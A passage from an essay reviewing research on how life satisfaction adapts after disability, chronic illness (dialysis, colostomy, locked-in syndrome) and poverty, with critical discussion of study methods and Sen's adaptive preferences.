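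Fixed effects reduce this problem by comparing each person with themselves over time. Oswald and Powdthavee also tested for it and found that becoming disabled did not significantly raise the chance of leaving the survey the following year, and that people with low satisfaction were not significantly more likely to leave. When they limited the British analysis to people who took part every year, the estimated recovery in life satisfaction after severe disability rose from about 32% to 64%, and they could no longer rule out a full recovery after moderate disability.

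But the same restriction reduced the estimated adaptation in their German data. If the people who stayed for the whole survey were simply more resilient, the restriction should have raised the estimate in both countries. So dropout probably doesn't explain all of the recovery, but it isn't clear which way it biases the estimates.

### Full recovery among German men

Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez found more adaptation than either of the earlier papers. In *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (2010), he studied men aged 21 to 58 in the German survey and concluded that those who became disabled eventually return to the satisfaction level of those who did not.

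*Longitudinal Analysis of the Domains of Satisfaction Before and After Disability* (2012) examined 504 men who became disabled and estimated separate effects for the years before and after onset, which can reveal a decline before onset and an uneven recovery after it. Life satisfaction recovered completely within five years. Satisfaction with leisure took three years to recover, and satisfaction with household income and housing took five. Satisfaction with health rose again after its initial drop but stayed below its earlier level.

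The age limit may explain part of the contrast with Lucas, since men under 59 are less likely to be in the decline that precedes death. The definition of disability may also matter, because the 2012 paper counted anyone who rated their satisfaction with their health at 2 or below as disabled. Some men therefore entered the disabled group in an especially bad year, and ratings selected for being low tend to be higher the next time. This could exaggerate the initial drop and the early rebound, but it would not by itself explain a full return five years later.

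Anusic and colleagues found less recovery in Switzerland. They fitted a curve with separate terms for people's earlier satisfaction, the largest change around the event, the level at which people eventually settled, and how fast they reached it. They also used a comparison group to account for normal changes in satisfaction with age. Even after this adjustment, the change in satisfaction after disability was relatively long-lasting.

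### Satisfaction recovers more than self-rated health

Two newer studies measured health and life satisfaction separately. *Can time heal all wounds?* (De Hond, Bakx and Versteegh, 2018) used a survey of people aged 50 and over in 18 European countries and Israel to study about 5,300 people who developed difficulties with everyday tasks such as shopping, cooking or managing money. It used a fixed-effects model for answers in ordered categories, which estimates an underlying level of satisfaction or health in units that don't correspond directly to points on the 0 to 10 scale.

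In their model, the effect depends on how long the difficulties have lasted and how many there are. Adding up the coefficients for someone with two difficulties gives:

| Time since onset | Life satisfaction | Self-rated health |
|---|---|---|
| Before onset | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| Up to 2 years | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| 2.1 to 5.5 years | −0.03 | −0.43 |
| More than 5.5 years | 0.28 | −0.41 |

Life satisfaction returns to its original level, while self-rated health falls sharply and stays low. A person with four difficulties would regain about three quarters of the satisfaction they initially lost.

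These figures hold the number of difficulties constant. But an older person who starts with two difficulties may well have four a few years later, which would lower their satisfaction again. This may help explain why Lucas found so little adaptation. People could be adapting to the difficulties they already have while developing new ones, so their average satisfaction barely rises.

Stöckel and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, found a similar pattern among 9,543 people in Understanding Society, a large UK household survey. Life satisfaction and self-assessed health both fell substantially at the onset of a long-standing illness or disability and then partly recovered, with life satisfaction recovering more. The sizes of the drop and the recovery varied considerably by demographic group and severity.

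If people became more satisfied mainly because their bodies had healed, their health ratings should have risen about as much. They didn't, so better health is unlikely to be the main reason. People may instead have found suitable work or a more accessible home, got used to their condition, or lowered their standard for a good life. A general tendency to give higher marks after an illness should have raised both ratings, so the difference is some evidence against rescaling. It isn't conclusive, because people may rescale "satisfied with life" more easily than "good health". De Hond and colleagues suggest that the health question keeps respondents' attention on their limitations, while the satisfaction question lets them consider the rest of their lives.

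### Severity, age and temperament

Averages combine people who recover fully with people who never do. Severity seems to explain part of the difference. Oswald and Powdthavee used officially assessed degrees of disability, from 0 to 100%, in the German data. With fixed effects, three years at 50% lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points on the 0 to 10 scale, and three years at 100% lowered it by 0.36. Another analysis of Understanding Society, covering 2009 to 2018, found a much larger loss among people whose disability was both severe and long-term. Their satisfaction was 0.7 to 1.3 points lower on a 7-point scale for up to seven years, with no sign of a return to the earlier level. This is compatible with an average recovery like the one Stöckel and colleagues report, if milder cases account for most of that recovery.

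*The Effect of Disability Onset Across the Adult Life Span*, which also uses the German survey, finds that people who became disabled between 40 and 64 were more likely to adapt. People with milder disabilities and more active social lives were better at maintaining their satisfaction.

Personality may affect how well people adapt to disability. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (Boyce and Wood, 2011) used personality scores collected before onset from 307 people who became disabled. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people reported life satisfaction 0.32 standard deviations higher than moderately disagreeable people did. Agreeable people may get more help from friends and family, but they may also be less inclined to complain to an interviewer. The finding needs confirmation in other surveys, since Replication Index reports that similar research on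 personality and unemployment has produced no robust results.

*How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* (Griffith University, 2024) summarises ten years of data on more than 3,700 disabled people. On a measure of physical and mental health, about 33% had consistently high scores, 19% improved, 12% declined and 36.5% had consistently low scores. The researchers concluded that the disability paradox did not really hold up, but they did not measure life satisfaction. A person with a serious physical disability may have a low health score and still be satisfied with their life, which is what the paradox is about. The study also did not start at the onset of disability, so the improvements are not direct evidence of adaptation.

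Time alone may not make people who acquire a disability as satisfied with their lives as people born with one. In a 2014 study described by Replication Index, Bogart found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than people who acquired one later. The age of onset predicted satisfaction, but the number of years people had lived with the disability did not. If people got used to a disability over time, those who had lived with one for decades should have been more satisfied than those who had recently acquired one. Replication Index suggests that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while others have to revise an earlier idea and may never quite finish. If so, people's standards for a good life affect their satisfaction more than habituation does. However, people born with a disability may also have different conditions from people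 who acquire one, and this kind of comparison, like the 1978 study, lacks earlier ratings from the same people.

### Unemployment, widowhood and marriage

People recover more completely from some other events. Widowed Germans, for example, recovered slowly but came within about 0.15 points of their earlier satisfaction, according to Lucas's review. Widowed people can build new lives and sometimes find new partners, so their recovery may be due as much to restored circumstances as to hedonic adaptation.

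Unemployment follows a different pattern, with Replication Index reporting that people's satisfaction stays low while they are out of work and rises when they find a job. People do not become more satisfied as they get used to unemployment, or unusually satisfied when they start a new job, as we would expect if they judged their lives mainly against the recent past. Later studies with better controls did not reproduce early evidence that satisfaction remained lower after people returned to work. Much of the loss seems to come from lower income, which people continue to notice when they pay bills.

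Average changes in life satisfaction can hide large differences between people, as research on marriage shows. Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people over 15 years in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*. Lucas later put the standard deviation of the lasting change after marriage at about one point on the 0 to 10 scale. Although the average change was close to zero, about a third of people would therefore have ended up more than a point above or below where they started.

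*Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* proposes that people recover better from events unrelated to their own behaviour than from events it may have contributed to, such as divorce or job loss. Disability doesn't fit this pattern well. Most people do little to bring it on, yet several panel studies show drops in life satisfaction that last for years.

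Lucas's review discusses a suggestion by Frederick and Loewenstein that fits disability better. They thought people may adapt to a single loss or a stable medical condition but may struggle with one that changes or gets worse. Someone who has lost a leg can learn once what she can and can't do, while someone with multiple sclerosis may have to learn it again every year. The British survey's category of "long term sick or disabled" includes both, so a partial recovery on average could mean that people like the first have adapted almost completely and people like the second hardly at all.

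## Patients who rate their lives higher than the public expects

The panel surveys don't measure what outsiders expect, so they don't address the disability paradox directly. A gap between disabled people's ratings and outsiders' expectations could mean that outsiders guess badly, that disabled people rate their lives too highly, or both.

### The interviews that named the paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent.

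Albrecht and Devlieger proposed that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people and one's surroundings. They thought this explained why some people reported a poor life as well as why others reported a good one. Hoppe (2013) explains in *Chronic Illness as a Source of Happiness* that the people who rated their lives more highly had found this balance and did not suffer from pain, fatigue or a loss of control.

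The claim about balance is hard to test, because anyone who is content with their life will probably describe it as balanced. Pain, fatigue and loss of control are more informative, since researchers can measure them separately from satisfaction. If they explain most reports of a poor quality of life, whether someone has a disability matters less than how it affects them from day to day.

The 54.3% is only a small majority, and it describes people who were willing to talk to researchers about their disability. Everyone interviewed was disabled, so the interviews can't show whether disabled people are less satisfied than others.

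Hoppe objects to the word "paradox" because using it means assuming that health is the main thing that makes a life good. She interviewed people with multiple sclerosis, whom she found through patient societies in Dublin and Amsterdam. Sarah, a 57-year-old former doctor, spent most of the day in bed and relied on eight carers. She had replaced sport with other interests, such as the radio, and friends visited often. Anna, who was 35 and used a wheelchair for longer distances, said she had never judged herself on physical things, only on her studies, friends and family. She thought it would have been very different if she had been a top athlete or had children.

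Sarah had partly made up for what she lost by finding substitutes. Anna's case is simpler because the illness left most of what she cared about intact. Neither woman needed to lower her standards much to be satisfied, but an outsider who knew only the diagnosis would have expected both to be unhappy.

### Why the average can still be lower

Disabled people can be more satisfied with their lives than the public expects and still be less satisfied, on average, than other people. Suppose the public expects people with some disability to rate their lives at 3 out of 10, but they average 6 and everyone else averages 7.5. The paradox is the 3-point difference between the expected and actual ratings. The harm from the disability is reflected in the 1.5-point difference between their average and everyone else's.

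Large surveys do find lower averages for disabled people. Drum, Horner-Johnson and Krahn (2008) found that, among 303,822 American adults, those who had an activity limitation or used adaptive equipment reported worse health and more days of poor mental health than others. In the British survey that Oswald and Powdthavee used, severely disabled people were also less satisfied on average than people without a disability. But their average was just above the midpoint of the scale, so many of them must have rated their lives fairly well.

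Drum and colleagues also found that, among people who gave their health the same rating, disabled people reported more days of poor physical health and more days of poor mental health. So "good health" seems to mean something different to disabled people, perhaps because they don't count the disability as ill health. If people judge their life satisfaction in a similar way, equal satisfaction ratings could hide a real difference. Counting bad days, as this survey did, is one way to look for it.

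### Dialysis patients' moods during an ordinary week

In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people estimated it at 0.39. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) sampled people's moods through the day to find out which group was wrong.

Haemodialysis uses a machine to filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually for about three hours, three times a week. Patients can read, eat or sleep during treatment, but they must keep to a strict diet and drink little. Riis and colleagues compared 49 patients, who had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education.

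Participants in both groups carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random times, once in every 90-minute period of the day for most participants, and they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). At the end of the week, both groups recalled how they had felt and estimated how they would feel if they lived like a dialysis patient whom the researchers described. The patients also estimated how they would feel if they had never had kidney trouble.

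| Average mood, from −2 to +2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The dialysis patients' recorded mood was 0.13 points lower than the healthy people's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported test result implies a 95% interval from about 0.06 points in the patients' favour to 0.32 points against them, so the patients may have been somewhat less happy. The healthy people rated their own mood in a typical week at 0.67 and predicted that it would be −0.38 on dialysis, a drop of 1.05 points. Even the largest difference in the interval is less than a third of that predicted drop.

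The patients made a milder version of the same mistake. They thought they would have recorded 1.16 if they had always been healthy, well above the 0.83 that the healthy people recorded. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients imagine the joy of being cured, which would fade, rather than the ordinary life of someone who was never ill.

### Could the patients' answers be too high?

Of the 254 eligible patients at nine dialysis centres, 90 (35%) agreed to take part, so Riis and colleagues checked whether only the happier patients had joined. They gave a short questionnaire to 126 of those who had declined, and 79% answered. Those who answered reported an average mood of 0.74, similar to that of the participants. Most studies of patients do not include as good a check, although this one could not reach people too ill to come to the centre.

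The researchers made no similar check on the healthy group, whom they recruited through newspaper advertisements and paid $30 or $50. They did not match the two groups on income or employment. If the people who answered the advertisements were gloomier than most healthy people, the study would understate how much dialysis reduces happiness.

Patients may also overstate their mood to look as though they are coping, especially in front of people whose care they depend on. If the participants had done this with the interviewer, their interview estimates should have been higher than the moods they recorded alone. At the start of the week, the patients estimated their typical mood at 0.78, only slightly above the 0.70 they went on to record. At the end they recalled the week accurately, whereas healthy people remembered theirs as worse than it was. Some patients may also have overstated their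 mood on the handheld computer, but they would have had to do so about 39 times in a week.

Rescaling is harder to rule out. Riis and colleagues accept that a patient might call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". They doubt this happens, because an earlier study of theirs found an even larger gap between patients and the public when the points on the scale were clearly defined. Oddly, though, patients reported the same tiredness as the healthy group, 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 6, despite rating their general health much worse. Many of the patients who declined to take part said treatment had left them too tired even to fill in the short questionnaire. The participants may have been less tired than other patients, or they may have got used to tiredness and stopped giving it a high number.

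The study is stronger evidence that healthy people predict badly than that the patients had adapted. It has no mood ratings from before the illness or from the first weeks of treatment, and patients who had spent longer on dialysis were no happier than those who had started more recently. The patients may have adapted within a few months, or during the years of kidney disease that often come before dialysis. Dialysis may also never have lowered their mood very much.

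### Why healthy people guess too low

One explanation is the *focusing illusion*, which Schkade and Kahneman described in a 1998 paper about whether living in California makes people happy. When people estimate how much one thing would affect their happiness, they concentrate on what it would change and neglect what would stay the same. Someone imagining life on dialysis thinks of needles and the machine, and is less likely to think of phoning their sister or watching football, which dialysis patients also do.

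Some arithmetic shows how large this error could be. Three sessions of three hours take up 9 of roughly 112 waking hours in a week, or 8%. Suppose a patient's mood is −1 during treatment and the same as a healthy person's, 0.83, the rest of the time. The average for the week is then

0.08 × (−1) + 0.92 × 0.83 = 0.68

The result is very close to what the patients recorded, even though this calculation assumes no adaptation. A person who thought only about the treatment would guess −1. The example understates the burden of dialysis, since the diet and the worry continue between sessions, but it shows how someone could judge the treatment correctly and still badly misjudge the week as a whole.

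People may also fail to foresee adaptation. They would then predict too low a mood even if they pictured the whole week, because they would assume that the hundredth dialysis session feels as bad as the first. Reminding people of the other parts of life should correct a focusing illusion, while telling them how patients' feelings change over time should correct a failure to foresee adaptation. Riis and colleagues favour the failure to foresee adaptation as the explanation, and cite two earlier studies that make focusing a less plausible cause of the gap.

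A smaller part of the gap may arise because healthy people underestimate mood in general. They also underestimated their own moods, by 0.16 points before the week and 0.23 points after it. If they made the same error when estimating mood on dialysis, it would explain about a fifth of the 1.08 points by which they underestimated the patients' mood.

Contact with patients doesn't seem to correct low expectations of their quality of life. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff expected as much. This source is a campaign document against assisted suicide, so its choice of studies may be selective. Emergency staff see people in the first hours after an injury, which could make their predictions worse.

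Patients and the public may also disagree partly because they read the rating scale differently. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, found that ratings of a health condition depend on the perspective people take and the context of the question. But healthy people put dialysis on the unpleasant side of neutral, while patients put their own lives clearly on the pleasant side. Different readings of the scale can't explain that gap unless the two groups also disagree about what neutral means.

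### Current and former colostomy patients

If outsiders guess badly because they lack experience, people who used to have a condition should be good judges of it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Misremembering colostomies* with a postal survey of 195 people who had or used to have a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Surgeons had reversed the colostomies of 100 of them, restoring normal bowel function. The researchers also surveyed 567 members of the public online.

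Besides asking about current quality of life, they used a *time trade-off*, which measures how bad a condition is by how much life a person would give up to be without it. Suppose you have ten years left to live with a colostomy. How many of those 120 months would you give up to live the rest with a normal bowel? Someone who would give up none places no cost on the colostomy. If someone would give up at most x months, the value of life with a colostomy, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, is

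(120 − x) / 120

In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) report that colostomy patients in their research would give up a median of 18 months out of ten years of life to live without a colostomy. This values a year with a colostomy at 0.85 of a year without one. British decisions about new drugs rely on trade-offs of this kind, but use answers from the general public.

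Smith and colleagues found that former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did. The former patients' answers were close to the public's.

Evidence from colostomy patients is a problem for the view that happiness ratings fully capture patients' welfare. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, these patients report moods close to those of healthy people, yet half of them would give up at least 18 months of life to have the colostomy reversed. If only mood mattered to them, this would make no sense, because they would be giving up fairly happy life for almost no improvement in mood. People who have lived both with and without a colostomy also think it is worse than current patients do.

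The trade-offs are also evidence against dismissing the ratings. Current patients would give up less life to be rid of the condition than former patients or the public would. If they were secretly miserable and only used the happiness scale generously, their trade-offs should show it, because a month is the same length for everyone, which leaves little room for rescaling. Current patients therefore seem to find the condition more tolerable than other people do.

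The former patients may have misremembered how they felt. Smith and colleagues suggest that these patients inferred it from a theory about how a colostomy must have affected their lives. A woman who is glad to have had the reversal might reason that her life before it must have been bad. The dialysis patients' accurate recall is weak evidence against this, since they were remembering the past week and were still on dialysis.

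But the two groups may also have had different experiences. People who hated their colostomies had more reason to seek a reversal. Others may have known from the start that theirs was temporary, and so put less effort into learning to live with it. In either case, former patients could be accurately remembering lives that were worse than current patients' lives. Researchers would need to ask the same people before and after their reversals to tell faulty memory from a difference between the groups.

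Loewenstein and Ubel distinguish *experience utility*, how good or bad a person's life feels from moment to moment, from *decision utility*, how much a person values something, judging by what they choose or would give up for it. Patients care about meaning and what they can do, even when these have little effect on their mood. A government that counted only feelings might treat a rise in paraplegia as no loss to anyone's welfare, which Loewenstein and Ubel think is clearly wrong.

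But trade-offs can be mistaken too. The dialysis patients thought their mood would be about half a point higher if they had never been ill, several times the difference the study measured. If colostomy patients make the same error, they would give up some of those 18 months for happiness they would not get. Loewenstein and Ubel recommend combining both kinds of evidence in a way that depends on the case. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give a patient's good mood when the same patient would give up a year of life to change her condition.

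### People with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome provide an extreme test of the paradox. They are conscious but cannot speak or move their limbs, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave complete enough answers to include. The median respondent had been locked in for eight years. About half had regained some speech, and 70% had regained some movement in their limbs.

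Respondents rated their well-being from −5 (the worst period they had ever had) to +5 (the best period of their life before the syndrome). Bruno and colleagues counted ratings of 0 or more as happy. On that definition, 47 people (72%) were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 (28%) were unhappy, with a median of −4. An average of the whole sample would be around +1 and would hide the difference between the two groups.

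Bruno and colleagues chose this scale so that people would compare their lives with their own past rather than with other patients. They note that people may remember the time before their illness as better than it was, which would make present ratings too low. But ratings could also be too high, because the worst period of someone's life, which sets the bottom of the scale, may well be the first weeks of being locked in. Suppose that, on a fixed scale from 0 to 10, a man's life ranged from 4 to 9 before the stroke and is at 5 now. Measured against that range, his rating would be −3. If his first month after the stroke was at 0, the same life would be rated +0.6, and he would move from the unhappy group to the happy one. Using memories to set both ends of the scale makes the ratings clearer, but it doesn't make them comparable with a healthy person's.

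Selection is a much bigger problem here than in the dialysis study. Only 39% of the people invited were included in the analysis, and all of them belonged to an association, which suggests a stable condition and some social contact. People who replied but skipped the well-being questions were in more pain. If everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, only 28% of those invited were happy. If the missing people were half as likely to be happy as those who answered, the figure is 50%. So the survey shows that many people with locked-in syndrome say they are happy, but it doesn't establish that most of them are.

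Most respondents also needed help to answer, often from their carers. Bruno and colleagues told helpers not to influence the answers, but it is hard to tell your carer, by blinking, that your life is miserable. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* gives some reason for concern, since 49% of its 51 participants were in pain and most of those had not told clinical staff. They may have wanted to avoid complaining or found it too laborious to explain.

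Other evidence is consistent with Bruno and colleagues' main result. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of the research, concludes that patients' quality of life is better than caregivers and relatives assume. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed patients over six years. Nearly 75% of the 39 people in that follow-up had a stable or improved quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, and the severity of their physical handicap at the start did not predict their quality of life at the end. However, the follow-up included only people who had survived and were able to answer twice.

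As with the colostomy patients, these patients' choices don't fully match how they rate their lives. Only about half of the happy respondents in the French survey wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and just 14% of the unhappy ones did. This complicates the claims of happiness, as Bruno and colleagues admit, but doesn't refute them, since a person can enjoy their life and still fear waking up with further brain damage. The researchers also didn't ask healthy people of the same age, some of whom would refuse too. Only 4 of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it, though it was illegal in France at the time.

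Bruno and colleagues propose that patients who ask to die should wait until their well-being has settled, which may take up to a year after the stroke. Part of their evidence is that people who had been locked in for longer were more often happy. But they note that unhappy patients may die sooner, which could produce the same pattern. Everyone in their sample had been locked in for more than a year, so the survey has no ratings from the proposed waiting period.

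## Poverty, famine and satisfied answers

Most of the patients described so far had adjusted to an illness or injury that nobody could undo. Poverty is different because governments can often relieve it. But they may decide they don't need to if poor people say they are satisfied. The economist Amartya Sen has warned about this since the 1980s.

### Sen's claim

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen finds it unbelievable that the man is doing well just because he is satisfied. He accepts that happiness is valuable but rejects the view that nothing else counts towards a person's standard of living.

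In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) explains how such satisfaction could arise. People who have been deprived for a long time may be used to inequality, not know that their society could change, or have given up hope that it will. It makes sense for them to "take pleasure in small mercies" and to want only what seems within reach, because this protects them from constant disappointment. A survey of happiness or satisfied desires will then understate how deprived they are.

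In the terms used earlier, this is a reference-point shift, so the man in Sen's example really is satisfied. (Philosophers discuss such attitudes under the name of adaptive preferences.)

Sen says only that deprived people *may* respond this way, so a handful of real cases would prove him right. Anyone deciding how far to trust a survey of poor people also needs to know how often this happens. The data Sen used are about health.

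### Illness reports from Singur, Kerala and Bihar

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in Singur, near Calcutta. Sen discussed the results in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only about one in forty widows.

The widows were probably not that much healthier. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care. Sen reports that in the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only about 93 in India. These figures suggest that Indian women's health was getting less attention than men's, though they are only indirect evidence about Singur because the Indian figure covers the whole country four decades after the survey.

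Sen's explanation is that the widows thought of their aches and weakness as normal. But they may instead have felt ill and thought it improper to complain, or they may not have been answering about themselves. Sen mentions a common observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would either find the question unintelligible or answer for her family. He doesn't conclude that she has no welfare of her own, since being undernourished is bad for her whether or not she thinks about it in those terms.

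Widowers could also remarry much more easily than widows, so the men who remained widowers may have been older or sicker than average. This could explain some of the gap between half and one in forty, but probably not all of it.

Sen (2002) also compares Indian states in *Health*, a short editorial in a medical journal. Kerala had the highest life expectancy in India, at about 74 years, and by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had low life expectancy, poor schools and medical facilities, and the lowest rate of reported illness. In disease-by-disease comparisons, Americans reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and access to doctors are better at recognising illness, while people who grow up surrounded by untreated disease may think treatable symptoms are normal.

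The charts printed with Sen's editorial compare figures from different periods, with life expectancies from the mid-1990s, Indian illness rates from the mid-1970s and American ones from the mid-1980s. But Mukherjee (2024) reports in *Health and Curative Health Care in Bihar* that Bihar still had the lowest illness rate in a national survey of 2017–18, tied with Assam at 25 ill people per 1,000. The contrast with life expectancy has become less clear, at least for men. Bihar now ranks eighth among the major states for men's life expectancy and 16th for women's.

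Some of Kerala's extra illness may also be real, because good medical care keeps ill people alive. Sen notes that the pattern holds among people of the same age, so having more old people doesn't fully explain it. But suppose 100 people in each state develop heart disease at 60, and 70 of them survive to 70 in Kerala but only 40 in Bihar. Kerala will then have more ill 70-year-olds than Bihar even if everyone reports their health accurately.

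Giving survey respondents medical tests avoids this problem. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared Indians' reports of high blood pressure and lung disease with diagnostic tests, and found that the reports substantially understated both. This confirms that self-reports miss a lot of disease, but it supports Sen's explanation less strongly, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. Someone who has never had it measured can't report it, whatever her expectations.

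### From health to life satisfaction

Suppose a woman in Bihar has high blood pressure, doesn't know it, and rates her life satisfaction at 7. Her belief that she is healthy is false, but her 7 may be accurate, because the question was how satisfied she is. Sen similarly concedes that a person who feels pain is in pain, and that no doctor can overrule her. So being wrong about whether she has a disease is no evidence that she is wrong about how satisfied she is.

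Sen's explanation applies better to symptoms a person does notice. If a woman gets breathless every time she fetches water and thinks this happens to everyone her age, she won't count it against her life when she rates it. She will be more satisfied than a woman in Kerala who has the same lung condition but knows that a doctor could help. On a life-satisfaction theory of welfare, she is also better off in that respect, which Sen finds absurd.

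Reluctance to complain could also affect her answer, but then the 7 would overstate how satisfied she is, which would be a problem on any theory of welfare. We can't learn from the health data how common either case is, because the comparisons concern illness rather than satisfaction. For that we need to know how poor people answer when asked about their lives as a whole.

### Poorer people usually report less satisfaction

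If people generally adjusted their wants to whatever they had, poor countries should report about as much satisfaction as rich ones. On the Cantril ladder they report much less. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, summarise the 2022 edition of the *World Happiness Report*, an annual ranking based on Gallup's polls. No country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. (The upper cut-off has not held. Costa Rica, which is well below $40,000, averaged more than 7 in the 2025 edition.)

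The link with income is weaker when people are asked how satisfied they are with their lives, as in the World Values Survey, another large international poll. In its most recent round, Galbraith and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's income and its average answer. The survey covers only 40% of the countries in Gallup's poll, which may partly explain the result. But the answers were also about a point higher than the ladder ratings for the same countries, and earlier comparisons found a larger gap at low incomes. The ladder asks people to imagine the best possible life, which may lead them to think about money. If so, either the ladder exaggerates how dissatisfied poor people are or the satisfaction question misses some of their dissatisfaction.

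Comparisons between countries also mix income with everything else that differs between places like Denmark and Malawi. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, studied almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. They found that people were less satisfied with their lives when they were poor, and less satisfied still the further they were below the poverty line. They found little adaptation as a period of poverty went on, writing that "poverty starts bad and stays bad". No particular reason for becoming poor accounted for the lack of adaptation.

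This result is stronger than the ones for disability, where researchers disagree about how much people recover. Since poor people's answers didn't improve, rescaling probably didn't inflate them much. But people could still have adapted somewhat even though their reported satisfaction stayed flat. Savings run out, and a broken washing machine that was a nuisance in the first year may be a disaster in the fourth. If life in poverty gets harder over time, people may have to lower their standards to stay as satisfied as they were in the first year.

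The bigger limitation is that the German study covers different people from those Sen had in mind. Sen was writing about people who may never have known anything but poverty and who accept their position as legitimate. Germans who fall into poverty mostly remember not being poor, and they can see how their neighbours live. The study is good evidence that a few years of poverty don't make people content in a rich country, but it is much weaker evidence about a woman who was born into a landless family in Bengal and expected to stay there.

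### Satisfaction by domain in Calcutta

The best-known study of satisfaction among very poor people is *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001). The psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slums, did sex work or were homeless, and asked how satisfied they were with life as a whole and with particular parts of it.

*Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), a blog post that quotes a popular account of the study, gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 is neutral:

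| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Life as a whole | 1.93 |
| Life as a whole, Calcutta University students | 2.43 |
| Morality | 2.56 |
| Food | 2.55 |
| Family | 2.50 |
| Friends | 2.40 |
| Income | 2.12 |

The poor respondents in this study were slightly dissatisfied with their lives overall, although people often cite it as evidence that the poor are surprisingly happy. Their average was half a point below the students', a quarter of the length of the scale. Their satisfaction with individual domains of life was surprisingly high. Even income, the lowest-rated domain, scored above neutral and above life as a whole.

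These people rated every domain of their lives higher than their lives as a whole, which is odd. Perhaps the domains left out something important, such as safety or their children's future. Or perhaps people compared their friends with other people's friends, but compared their lives as a whole with the lives of richer people. Someone who looked only at the domain ratings would conclude that these people were fairly content, but they didn't say so when asked directly.

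The high rating for food fits Sen's worry best, because it is harder to believe that people this poor eat well than that they have loving families or good friends, which cost little. A nutritionist could check by recording their diets, weighing them and testing their blood. If many of the people who were satisfied with their food were undernourished, that would come close to showing the contentment with small mercies that worried Sen. If they were eating reasonably well, their satisfied answers would be correct.

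For *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, Biswas-Diener and Diener (2005) interviewed 186 homeless people on the streets of Calcutta, in California and in a tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Average life satisfaction was slightly negative in both American groups but positive in the Calcutta group. The groups differed most in their satisfaction with social life.

In *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, a magazine article about his work in Calcutta, Biswas-Diener emphasizes the importance of relationships. He writes that even sex workers with bad childhoods and dismal working conditions often found comfort in their children and each other, though he also thinks the results don't support romantic ideas about the noble poor. His explanation is plausible, but homeless Californians also have richer people to compare themselves with. The two countries may also differ in who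 becomes homeless. If Americans become homeless more often after a breakdown or an addiction, and Calcuttans more often because their whole family is poor, the Americans could be less satisfied for reasons that have little to do with expectations or community.

### High scores in villages with little cash

Galbraith and colleagues found much higher satisfaction in some very poor places. They interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, most of them in Indigenous or rural communities that live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. The researchers added a question about life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, to a survey about local effects of climate change. Few people had regular wages, so the researchers estimated income from the market value of things people had bought, such as motorbikes, phones and cooking pots.

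Average satisfaction across the sites was 6.8, although most had an estimated income of less than $1,000 a person per year. Four sites averaged more than 8, about as high as the richest countries or higher. But the range was wide:

| Site | Bought possessions per person | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Western highlands, Guatemala | $560 | 8.6 |
| Juruá River, Brazil | $232 | 8.4 |
| Shangri-la, China | $3,149 | 7.9 |
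| Tsimane' territory, Bolivia | $141 | 6.3 |
| Ordos Desert, China | $4,376 | 5.3 |
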